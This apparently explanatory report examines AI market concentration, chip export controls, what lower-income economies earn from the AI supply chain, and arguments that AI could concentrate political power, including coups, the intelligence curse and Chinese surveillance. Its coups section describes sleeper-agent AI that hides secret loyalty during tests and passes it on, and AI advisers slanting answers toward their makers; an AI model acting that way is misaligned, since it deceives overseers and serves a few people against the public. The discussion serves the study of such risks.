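Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 a year to run for each user, one developer with 100 million users would spend $15 per user in the first year. Two developers that each trained such a model and had 50 million users would spend $25 per user. Users also generate data that developers can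 use to improve their models, so the leader could pull further ahead. Vipra and Korinek expected fierce competition among less capable models, which have more developers and cost less to train.

So far, leading AI developers have faced more competition than this argument implies. The OECD tracks the "AI economic frontier", the best performance available at each price. The number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer usually stays there for only a few months. The number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent.

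A developer can reach the economic frontier by offering the cheapest model of middling quality, so the eight companies on it may not all be able to build the most capable models. For a small business in Dhaka or Accra, competition among cheap models may matter more. Falling prices per token (the chunks of text that models process) don't always make a task cheaper. AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots, and an agent that uses ten times as many at a fifth of the old price costs twice as much.

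The economies of scale that Vipra and Korinek described are real, but something must be offsetting them. One likely factor is that models lose their lead so quickly that last year's training run gives little protection this year. Another is that investors have been willing to fund several developers at once. The OECD warns that the risks to competition are likely to grow as leading developers use their own AI to improve the next version and make preferential deals with chip and cloud companies. If investors became more cautious, companies that could pay for training with profits from other businesses would be in the strongest position.

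Akimitsu's low index for model use is weaker evidence of competition than it looks. His usage shares come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models through one connection, and its customers want to switch easily. The data leave out, for example, people who use ChatGPT on a phone and banks that buy directly from OpenAI. The same limitation applies to his finding that Chinese developers accounted for about 66 percent of use on the platform in July 2026 and American developers for 33 percent.

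Open-weight models offer the clearest protection against a dominant supplier, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines scores from many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a wider gap of six to seven months for cyber tasks and about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

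The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests. That would make a four-month lag closer to eight. The post also notes that private tests could exaggerate the gap, because testers may run open models through outside providers that serve degraded versions. Either way, a lag of less than a year is unimportant for a ministry that wants a chatbot to answer questions about planting maize. It matters more for cyberdefence and fraud detection, because attackers can use the newest models too.

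Companies may not keep releasing open-weight models. The World Bank reports that the open share of newly released "notable" models fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025. Meta, which had released several strong open-weight models, released Muse Spark as a closed model in 2026. Companies usually open a product when doing so earns them more in a related market than they lose by giving it away, and that can change. Chinese companies now supply many of the most widely used open-weight models, so a country that uses them to avoid depending on American companies depends on Chinese companies to keep releasing them.

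Developers have also begun to hold back their most capable closed models. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous for general release, and the company gave access only to selected organisations. Restricting access makes sense for safety, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. But the OECD expects selective access to favour large incumbents in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance. A bank in Nairobi without access would have to defend itself with weaker tools than its larger foreign competitors use.

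The application layer has the least data on concentration. It is also the easiest layer to enter, because a developer can build on somebody else's model. The number of AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, grew from about 150 in 2011 to more than 206,000 in 2025. India had more AI activity there than any rich country except the United States. But these figures count code and are a poor guide to revenue. A company in Bangalore that builds on a foreign model pays its supplier for each query, and can lose its customers if the supplier adds the same feature to its own product. Companies that own phone systems or office software can also make their AI the default, and many users never change a default.

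### Investment, research and talent

The most quoted figure on research comes from the United Nations trade and development agency, UNCTAD. Its *AI's $4.8 trillion future* reports that 100 companies, mainly in the United States and China, account for 40 percent of the world's corporate spending on research and development. The figure covers every industry, including drug trials and car engines, and leaves out universities and government laboratories, so the share for AI research alone could be quite different.

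UNCTAD also notes that Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft each have a market value of around $3 trillion, close to the GDP of the whole African continent. This comparison is less useful because a company's market value is what investors would pay for all its future profits, while GDP is what a place produces in one year.

The World Bank reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are likely to spend more than $750 billion on capital projects in 2026, which is more than Argentina's annual output. An earlier forecast in the OECD brief was $660 billion for the five largest American technology companies, up from $400 billion in 2025. These totals include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and spending abroad, such as a data centre that Microsoft builds in India. Including spending abroad is right for the question of who collects the profits, but it overstates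 how much of the equipment is in the United States.

Counts of models give a different ranking. According to Akimitsu, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models from 2025 in Epoch AI's data, and American organisations released 68. Each model counts once, however many people use it. Akimitsu also reports that the concentration index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models. The 2025 shares give an index of about 4,000, still more than twice the American threshold for high concentration.

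The World Bank also followed the movements of 658,000 people who had contributed to AI research or new models. In an average month between 2011 and 2024, the United States had a net gain of about 197 of them, while India had a net loss of 200. The data exclude China. In 2025, India still had 50,460 of these specialists, second only to the United States with 220,520. The American net gain fell from 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. If this continues, more specialists might stay in or return to countries such as India, though they would still need computing power to do frontier research.

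### What governments can block

The United States tightened its chip export controls again in November 2026. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company, wherever it operated, whose headquarters or parent company was in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that a new rule, in effect since 19 November, adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries. Officials say chips sent to these five are more likely to end up somewhere else.

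The rule also covers renting computing power. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to sell advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from the embargoed countries. The threshold is the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier has to assume it needs a licence. Centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The background is a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's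 *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

Companies with headquarters in the United States don't need the new licence to send chips to their own operations in the five countries, as long as they report what they do. Indonesian companies must apply to American officials for a licence to buy their own advanced chips, which gives them a reason to rent from American cloud companies instead. That reason is stronger if officials are reluctant to grant licences.

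The same rule formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of model weights. The United States never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Some countries now get better terms through negotiation. The United Arab Emirates needs licences for most advanced chips, but officials presume they will grant them. Few lower-income economies have as much to offer in return.

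China has used its position in a similar way. It began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and cut off American buyers a year later. Gallium then became much more expensive in other countries, according to Akimitsu. In April 2025 China extended licensing to seven rare-earth elements, and in October it announced much wider controls. After a trade truce with the United States, it suspended the wider controls and the gallium ban for a year. Most lower-income economies have no part in these disputes, but a factory in Vietnam that needs rare-earth magnets can still run short because of them.

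The United States and China also try to attract foreign customers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad, with support from government lenders. Under the Digital Silk Road, which began in 2015, Chinese companies have built telephone networks, undersea cables and data centres in many lower-income economies, often with Chinese loans. The World Bank finds that the signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing the AI supply chain, have strong defence, economic and trade ties with the United States.

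A ready-made package helps a government with few engineers, since one supplier is responsible for making everything work. It also makes leaving expensive, because the parts work better with each other than with other products. The World Bank warns that countries that combine technology from several powers may find the parts incompatible. The governments these arrangements would affect have little influence over them. UNCTAD counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that are absent from the major discussions on AI governance.

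### Building AI at home

AI sovereignty is a loose term for a country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. The World Bank advises most lower-income economies against trying to achieve it in full, mainly because of the cost. Training frontier models and making advanced chips require investment that most governments can't afford, and newcomers would still face rivals with more experience, users and specialists. Those rivals have already paid for development and can serve another customer at little cost. The price of processing a million tokens with a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, for example, fell from around $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later. The bank also thinks that local obstacles often matter more than foreign ones, such as when a nurse can't use a diagnostic tool because she can't charge her phone.

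Some governments that pursue sovereignty in AI have funded their own models because commercial developers have little reason to serve people who speak languages with few paying customers. The OECD reports that models still perform much worse in many languages than in English. India's cabinet approved about $1.25 billion in 2024 for the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing power and supports companies such as Sarvam AI that train models in Indian languages. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence has released an open-weight model, Latam-GPT.

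This argument is sound, but it mostly supports adapting open-weight models to local languages, which the World Bank also recommends. A country can do that without training a frontier model from scratch.

The stronger reply is that a country running its tax office and hospitals on foreign AI could face a sudden price rise, a service failure, or a decision in Washington or Beijing that cuts it off. The World Bank accepts that access could get worse, so the disagreement is about how likely that is and which kind of independence would help. A nationally owned data centre with Nvidia chips still depends on American licences for replacements and upgrades, but it would keep working for some years after a cut-off, while a rented service could stop the same day. This is a good case for a modest reserve, with downloaded models, enough chips to run the most important public services, and staff who know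 how to use them. It is a much weaker case for trying to match companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### What lower-income economies earn from the chain

Some lower-income economies already sell into the AI value chain. The World Bank finds that their exports and start-up activity are growing as the chain expands, but only a few companies capture the value. China is by far the largest earner in the group, with companies in almost every layer of the chain, so totals for lower-income economies can be high even if the rest earn very little.

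Mining countries supply much of the raw material for chips. In 2025 the Democratic Republic of Congo produced 52 percent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in components inside advanced chips. Rwanda produced 16 percent and Nigeria about the same. Guinea has the largest reserves of bauxite, the aluminium ore from which almost all gallium comes, and it sent 81.5 percent of its exports to China in 2022. Guinea is paid for the ore, and Chinese refineries earn the money from the gallium they extract. Indonesia banned bauxite exports in 2023 so that companies would build refineries there. This could keep more of the money in the country if the refineries are efficient enough to compete.

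Copper exporters have done better without refining much themselves. The world price rose from about $6,175 a tonne in 2020 to about $13,070 in the first half of 2026, according to Akimitsu. AI explains only part of the rise, because data centres are one of many sources of demand for copper. For a country such as Zambia, this gain in the terms of trade could still offset some of AI's harm to other exports, but it lasts only as long as the price stays high, and some of the profit goes to foreign mining companies.

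Export figures generally overstate what a country keeps. If a factory imports $70 of parts, assembles them and sells the product for $100, its exports are $100 but it has added only $30, and some of that may go to a foreign owner as profit. The lower-income economies that keep more have usually moved into harder work over time. Malaysia spent decades assembling, testing and packaging chips, then learned to make simpler ones. In August 2025 the Malaysian company SkyeChip launched the country's first home-designed advanced AI chip. Fifteen months later, a new American rule made it harder for chip factories to show that advanced chips by designers in Malaysia fall outside the export controls, so SkyeChip may now have more trouble getting its designs made abroad.

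## Arguments that AI could concentrate political power

Market shares show who sells AI, but they don't explain how a seller or a government could use it to gain power over other people. Four accounts try to explain this, mostly with rich democracies in mind. They differ over whether anyone has to plot to seize power, but they share a basic argument:

1. Rulers and owners have always needed many people to work, pay taxes, run offices and fight.
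2. AI could do most of that work.
3. People lose bargaining power when nobody needs them.
4. Elections, courts and other institutions wouldn't make up for the loss.

If all four statements are true, power moves to whoever controls the AI, even if the AI always does what its owners want. The argument is about AI far more capable than today's. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, worked on two of the four accounts. She told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never improved again. She would still expect some companies to have a lot of influence, but within the historical range.

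People can put pressure on those in charge in several ways, and AI would have to do something different to remove each of them.

| What people can do | What would take away this leverage |
|---|---|
| Strike or quit | AI that does their job at a similar cost |
| Avoid or refuse taxes | State income from AI companies, minerals or foreign lenders |
| Refuse orders as soldiers or officials | AI that runs offices and weapons for the leader |
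| Protest or revolt | Surveillance and force that a few people can operate |
| Vote leaders out | Control over candidates, information or the count |

Workers who lose their jobs to AI can still vote and protest, and unemployment might make them more likely to protest. Job losses alone therefore aren't enough to make citizens powerless. AI would also have to change how the state raises money, keeps order or holds elections.

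### Coups that need few supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar note in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can ignore an order and workers can go on strike. The paper identifies three risk factors that could weaken this protection.

One argument concerns AI that is loyal to a single leader. A human officer has friends and relatives outside the army and may put the law above an order, whereas an AI system follows whatever priorities its makers gave it. If a government trains its systems to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, they may carry out an illegal order. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace striking workers, and later the allies who helped him take power.

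Another argument is that a developer could build an AI system that behaves normally in tests but is secretly loyal to one person. Researchers have shown that a model can act as a "sleeper agent", hiding its real goal until it has a chance to act on it. The risk grows if AI takes over the work of building new AI, because there would be fewer employees to notice anything wrong, and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next.

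The last risk factor is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design, while everyone else had much weaker systems. Developers already hold back some of their most capable models for safety reasons, so it matters who inside a company can use them and who oversees that use.

All three risk factors require AI that outperforms top human experts at the skills that matter for seizing power. The loyalty of AI soldiers and officials matters only once governments and armies depend on AI, but exclusive access to highly capable AI could be dangerous earlier. Forethought's researchers think the risk is much higher if one project is far ahead, but that some risk remains when several companies are equally capable.

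They also note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. This makes the argument more plausible, because AI wouldn't have to replace a whole army. But AI may also add little to the risk of a coup in countries where small groups can already seize power. Soldiers took over in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023 without needing AI. In such countries, AI would probably matter more afterwards, by helping a new ruler watch opponents and survive the next coup attempt.

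Poor governments currently have little financial reason to replace soldiers or police with robots. Forethought's researchers cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, while a police officer who earns $10 for an eight-hour day costs $1.25 an hour. By the same estimate, mass production could bring the robot's cost below $1 an hour, less than the officer's. A ruler who fears the army might pay more for robots anyway, and software that reads messages or recognises faces is much cheaper than robots.

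### Wealth and what people know

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, also covers coups, but adds two ways power could become concentrated without one. The first is wealth. Rich people can already buy influence, but hiring labour is slow. A billionaire with a large project must find willing people with the right skills, and organisations become harder to run as they grow. Amazon, for example, needs about 1.5 million people. If AI could do the work, its owner could expand the workforce by buying more computing power, and the extra work would bring in more money. Hadshar expects rich people to have much better access to AI than others, which would widen the gap between them.

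In the extreme case, one company or country becomes richer than the rest of the world combined. No company currently earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP. A company with 1 percent of the world's output that grew by 50 percent a year, while everyone else grew by 3 percent, would need about 12 years to match the rest of the world and about 24 to reach 99 percent of world output. It would have to keep its lead over rivals and its government's support throughout. Hadshar accepts that many complications make this outcome less likely. Gaining influence over a single small country would take far less money.

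The other way AI could concentrate power is by limiting or distorting what people know. Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including most of today's powerful people, but Hadshar thinks they might fail to unite against it because they wouldn't understand what was happening in time. Companies and governments could keep their plans secret, events could move too fast for people without the best AI to follow, and AI-run campaigns could target individual politicians. AI advisers could also favour the companies that made them, perhaps without anyone intending it. A minister who asks an assistant whether to limit its maker's power might get a slightly slanted answer and have no way to tell.

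Hadshar calls this the least studied of her three routes and doubts it would lead to extreme concentration by itself. It matters mainly because it weakens resistance to the other two. Experiments can measure how persuasive AI is, but it is much harder to measure whether a whole society has misunderstood its situation.

She also doubts that rich countries would support everyone in poor countries whose work AI had replaced, because they already let people there die of hunger when preventing it would cost them little. Rich countries do give some foreign aid, but a citizen of a poor country has no legal claim to it and no vote in the country that grants it, so aid is a weak substitute for a wage.

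### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any plot or sudden leap in technology. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, boycotting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't work without people. A company has to pay its workers enough to keep them, and a government has to keep enough taxpayers healthy and willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues call this second influence implicit alignment and think people overlook it because it has always been there.

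AI would gradually remove people's influence through decisions that are each reasonable. A firm replaces its accountants with AI because its rivals have done so, and a ministry automates benefit claims to save money. Firms and states that refuse to automate fall behind. Since wages pay for most consumer spending, people whose work AI has replaced also lose influence over what the economy produces. Students and employers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to acquire, which makes people less useful even before AI can do the work.

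Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people might become richer, through public payments or shares in companies, but steadily lose influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic goods because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. Poor households would feel this first because they spend a larger share of their income on basic goods. If food prices rise by 40 percent, a family that spends half its income on food needs 20 percent more income to eat the same.

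The usual answer to lost wages is for the state to tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues think this shifts the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes, and those in charge could stop the payments whenever they wanted. The government would also need fewer people in its police, army and courts, so fewer people could refuse an unjust order.

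Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse, but leave out how people's reactions can slow it down. He argues that people form movements, fight over new technology and change course, often before it has had its full effect. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it.

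This criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, such as governments trying to protect human work, but they mostly assert that competition and lobbying would overcome it. Resisting may cost less than they suggest. If a state spends 8 percent of national income on its employees, turning down AI that would halve the bill costs it 4 percent of national income a year. A stable democracy could choose to pay that to keep people in its courts and police, though a government at war or deep in debt would find it harder. But Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and the social conflict he expects could itself be dangerous.

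### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare advanced AI to oil. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource rather than from taxing its people. The resource curse is the claim that such states often end up with slower growth, more poverty and less democracy. Drago and Laine think a key reason is that these governments gain little from making citizens more productive. A government funded by oil needs only enough people to get the oil to port, so it has less financial reason to build schools than one funded by income tax.

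Drago and Laine think powerful actors look after ordinary people for two reasons: people produce taxes or profits, and people can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt. AI that could replace most workers would remove the financial reason, and AI in the police and army would weaken the threat. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes watching for this change in where governments get their money. Company taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. If rich countries moved towards relying this heavily on AI companies, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the change had begun.

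Some writers expect AI to concentrate power more than oil does. Oil eventually runs out, so its owners have a reason to build other industries, and oil states still need people to guard the wells and run the ministries. These writers expect neither limit to apply to AI. They add that even if parents prefer humans to teach their children, a government that no longer profits from educated workers may not pay teachers' salaries.

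Oil states differ greatly in how well their people fare, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists quoted by Drago and Laine, argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. So a government with little financial need for its people can still spend money on them if it fears they will revolt.

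### Why elites share power

The most influential economic theory of democratisation also gives fear a central role. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elites of nineteenth-century Europe wanted to prevent revolution, so they gave poorer people the vote, which led to much higher taxes on the rich. They argue that handing out money wasn't enough because nobody could trust the elites to keep doing it.

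Suppose workers can threaten a revolution only one year in five, during a crisis, and the elite can afford to pay each worker at most $100 in any year. The elite has no reason to keep paying once the crisis ends, so workers expect an average of only $20 a year. If a revolution would make each worker $50 a year better off, they will revolt despite the payment. Workers won't believe the elite if it promises to pay every year. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then vote for taxes in quiet years too.

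In this example, workers can threaten to revolt only occasionally. If they could revolt in any year, the elite would have to pay them every year and might never need to share power. If AI-run surveillance and security forces ended the threat, the elite would not need to do either. The theory therefore supports the claim that people could lose political influence, but they would lose it because they could no longer revolt. That could happen long after the economy stops needing their labor.

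Any deal to share the profits from AI would face a commitment problem. An AI company could promise to support displaced workers for life, but once it no longer needed them, they would have no way to hold it to the promise. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which reviewed the research behind that year's economics prize, bad institutions often persist because of a similar problem. The best time to secure a share, through public ownership or law, is while people still have something to bargain with.

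Elites can also try to overthrow a democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) points to many military coups in Latin America that aimed specifically to reduce redistribution. A democracy is safer when a coup is difficult and likely to fail. AI that made coups easier would therefore threaten democracy even in countries where citizens still voted and worked, which is the danger that Forethought's researchers describe.

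Some scholars favor a rival theory, in which the main demand for democracy came from newly rich groups who wanted protection from the state, and fear of the poor mattered less. If they are right, competing AI billionaires might defend courts and elections to protect themselves, although they might care little about protecting anyone else. The theory based on fear of the poor also explains why elites gave people the vote better than it explains how people keep it. Pensioners in rich democracies don't work and pose little threat of revolution, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions.

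### The dispute over oil and democracy

Scholars disagree about whether evidence from oil states shows that governments become less democratic when they don't need their people's taxes. Many studies found that authoritarian countries with more oil were less likely to become democracies, but most of these studies compared one country with another, which can mislead. For example, an absolute monarchy that found oil and stayed a monarchy strengthens the correlation between oil and dictatorship, even if oil had no effect on its government.

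Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008) compared each country with its own past. It found that dependence on oil and minerals wasn't associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it. The published version (2011) explains that earlier studies covered short periods and couldn't account for lasting differences between countries, such as a long history of strong kings. Haber and Menaldo's data run from 1800 to 2006.

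Their method also has a weakness, because a monarchy that would have become a democracy without oil looks unchanged when compared with its own past. Andersen and Ross challenged their analysis, arguing that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in oil-exporting countries took over the revenue that foreign companies had controlled. If so, an average over two centuries would hide the effect. In *Politics of the resource curse*, a review of the field, Ross still lists many unresolved puzzles and calls for new data.

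If Haber and Menaldo are right, a government's source of revenue does little harm to democracy, and the intelligence curse loses much of its historical evidence. If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm depends on whether the government itself receives the money. The American and Chinese governments could receive an AI windfall by taxing their own companies. Most lower-income economies are more like the oil exporters of the 1950s, whose oil made foreign companies rich. They could lose revenue from their own workers without gaining any from AI.

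Neither side can use oil states to test the whole argument, because these states all still need people to staff their armies and offices. They also found oil at very different stages of political development. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that strong institutions can make up for citizens' lost bargaining power, and that countries without them are most at risk.

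### What could keep power spread out

Competition between AI developers is one reason to doubt that power will end up in a few hands. As long as customers can switch between several similar models, no company can easily dictate terms to a government. Hadshar fears that one developer could end this protection by automating its own research and pulling far ahead, but she acknowledges that the feedback from AI speeding up AI research might be weak.

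Competition between AI sellers doesn't weaken a buyer who is already powerful. A ruler who wants obedient software for the police can buy it more cheaply when ten companies sell it, and an open-weight model has no seller who could refuse. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho expects AI companies to gain political power only if rivals can't catch up with them, but he thinks the elite could stop needing workers even in a competitive market. He considers these outcomes unlikely but catastrophic. Competition would also help the ruler's opponents, since journalists and activists could use the same cheap models.

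Governments also have great power over companies. They can tax them, break them up or take them over, and the United States can already stop a chip company from selling abroad. An AI company probably could not defy the American or Chinese government for long. But if a government took control of the most capable AI, the power would go to officials, and citizens would regain it only if they could control those officials. Carvalho expects leading AI companies to become partners of the security services. Hadshar warns that more government oversight could make it harder for companies to seize power and easier for officials to do so. Governments such as Ghana's and Bangladesh's have less power over AI companies because the companies' headquarters, staff and computers are elsewhere.

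Some work will need people for a long time. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50 percent chance that it could do all occupations by 2116. The two dates should be close together, so the gap is better evidence of the researchers' uncertainty than of either date. If AI did 90 percent of the work of running a country, the people who did the rest could become very hard to replace. Power station engineers, for example, could stop the whole system by walking out.

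The power of workers who remain essential wouldn't automatically help anyone else. A ruler could pay a few thousand engineers well and ignore everyone else, much as an oil state can look after its oil workers. Ten thousand essential people are also easier to bribe or watch than ten million. The remaining human jobs would protect better against concentrated power if they were spread widely, as farming, nursing and building are now, than if they were in a few control rooms.

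The vote may be the most important protection, because people keep it even if their work is no longer needed. Displaced workers would be numerous and angry, and politicians would compete for their support. Hadshar describes how elections could continue but lose their meaning. In her scenario, biased AI helps parties choose candidates who suit the big technology companies, voters choose whoever offers the best payments, and a small group decides everything else. That could happen, but it requires voters, courts, journalists and rival parties to all fail over many years. In a well-established democracy, this would probably happen slowly enough for people to see some of it coming.

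Elections do not protect people from concentrated power where the elections are already unfair. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Even fair elections only let voters choose their own government. Voters in Kenya, for example, can remove their president but have no say in a foreign company's decision to withdraw a service.

### One state that depends on its workers

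A hypothetical lower-income democracy has no oil and no AI companies. Its people work in farming, small trade and a few call centres, and many receive remittances, money sent home by relatives abroad. Of every $100 the government collects, $40 comes from taxes on formal wages, $45 from taxes on purchases and $15 from companies and other sources. Call-centre staff pay $15 of the wage taxes and $5 of the purchase taxes, and their employers pay $5 in company tax. Families spending remittances pay another $15 in purchase taxes.

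Suppose that foreign clients start using voice agents, which halves the service-export industry and the taxes it pays, and that rich countries hire fewer migrants, which cuts remittances by a third.

| Revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on formal wages | $40.00 | $32.50 |
| Taxes on what people buy | $45.00 | $37.50 |
| Company and other taxes | $15.00 | $12.50 |
| Total | $100.00 | $82.50 |

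If public salaries and interest on debt cost $75, the money left for everything else falls from $25 to $7.50. The actual loss would be smaller if the former call-centre agents found other work that the state could tax, and larger if local businesses that relied on their spending closed.

Taxes on wages and purchases provided 85 percent of this state's revenue before the change and still provide about 85 percent. The government is poorer, but it depends on its people as much as before. This is almost the reverse of the intelligence curse, in which the state grows rich without depending on its people. The curse would occur only if the government found a new source of money, such as fees from a foreign data centre, mineral royalties or payments from a country that had grown rich from AI.

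One part of Drago and Laine's argument would still apply. Suppose the state spends $1,500 to put a pupil through secondary school, and a graduate with a formal job pays $300 a year in tax. If 40 percent of graduates get such jobs, the state collects an average of $120 a year per pupil and recovers its money in 12.5 years. If only 10 percent do, it collects $30 a year and needs 50 years. Schooling has other benefits, and voters would still demand it, but a finance minister with $7.50 left would find it easier to cut.

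Gradual disempowerment in a lower-income country would probably happen through budget cuts. Renting software costs less than hiring clerks, so the tax office, the benefits agency and eventually the courts would come to rely on AI. Families that had lived on wages or remittances would need more help from a government with less money to provide it. Nobody would have planned this, and ministers could defend each decision. But the country would have fewer officials who understood how its systems worked, and citizens would find it harder to challenge a decision that no official could explain.

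Hadshar's argument about wealth fits this country better than the curse does, because a much richer foreign company would supply the software. The ministry's staff might use that company's assistant to prepare for negotiations over the company's contract. Carvalho describes how AI companies could deny a country access to critical applications, which he compares to a national strike. Even if the company never did this, a government that couldn't collect taxes without the software would consider the possibility whenever it thought about regulating or taxing its supplier. A reserve of open-weight models would reduce the risk, if the state could still afford one.

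A coup could also affect the country in two ways. First, a president who feared losing the next election might buy foreign surveillance software and use it against the opposition. Forethought's researchers recommend that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers and audit it for secret loyalties, but this small state can hardly afford one supplier and has few people who could carry out an audit. Second, there could be a coup in the United States or China. The researchers think that whoever seized power in the country with the most capable AI might go on to dominate the rest of the world, perhaps indefinitely. The small state might then face new terms for using software it could no longer do without.

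## Studies of AI in surveillance, lobbying and persuasion

The best evidence that AI can strengthen a government against its own people comes from China, one of the lower-income economies. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether police there bought more facial recognition software after unrest, and whether the software then made further unrest less likely.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

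Beraja and colleagues took their records of unrest from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. It lists 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, about a quarter of them protests. They matched the events with about three million government contracts, including 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

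Police buy the software where they expect trouble, so the cities with the most software could also have the most protests, even if it worked well. Because comparing places with and without the software would therefore be misleading, Beraja and colleagues used the weather instead. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, thunder or heavy rain affects whether people in a particular city join in, and the police can't influence the weather.

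In the raw data, when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), police purchases of AI rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The rise was 0.38 when counting only the unrest that the weather predicted. That figure depends on how the software randomly divided the data, though, and the median over 100 random divisions was 0.24. It seems fairly certain that police buy more AI after unrest, but the size of the increase is less certain.

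The weather also helped to show whether the software worked. For example, weather that would normally add four incidents in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, would add about three if the local police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI than average, and about two if they had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software made no measurable difference.

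The weather is random, but cities chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more might have had better-run governments that were good at calming people down. Beraja and colleagues checked this by looking at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no clear effect on unrest. That makes the police software the most likely cause of the reduction. The estimate is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is compatible with anything from almost no reduction in unrest to a reduction of about half. The study also relies on news reports, so if police with better surveillance also kept journalists away, reported unrest would fall even if actual unrest didn't. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how politically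 sensitive they are.

Police departments that bought the software hired fewer people the following year, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the closest thing to a measurement of AI replacing people whom a ruler used to need. It fits Forethought researchers' argument that AI could leave fewer people in a position to refuse an order, although hiring figures don't measure whether the remaining officers were more obedient.

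Police purchases also helped the companies that made the software. In the two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of nearly half. Some of these were for commercial customers such as shops. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, but they say China's political stability doesn't rest mainly on AI.

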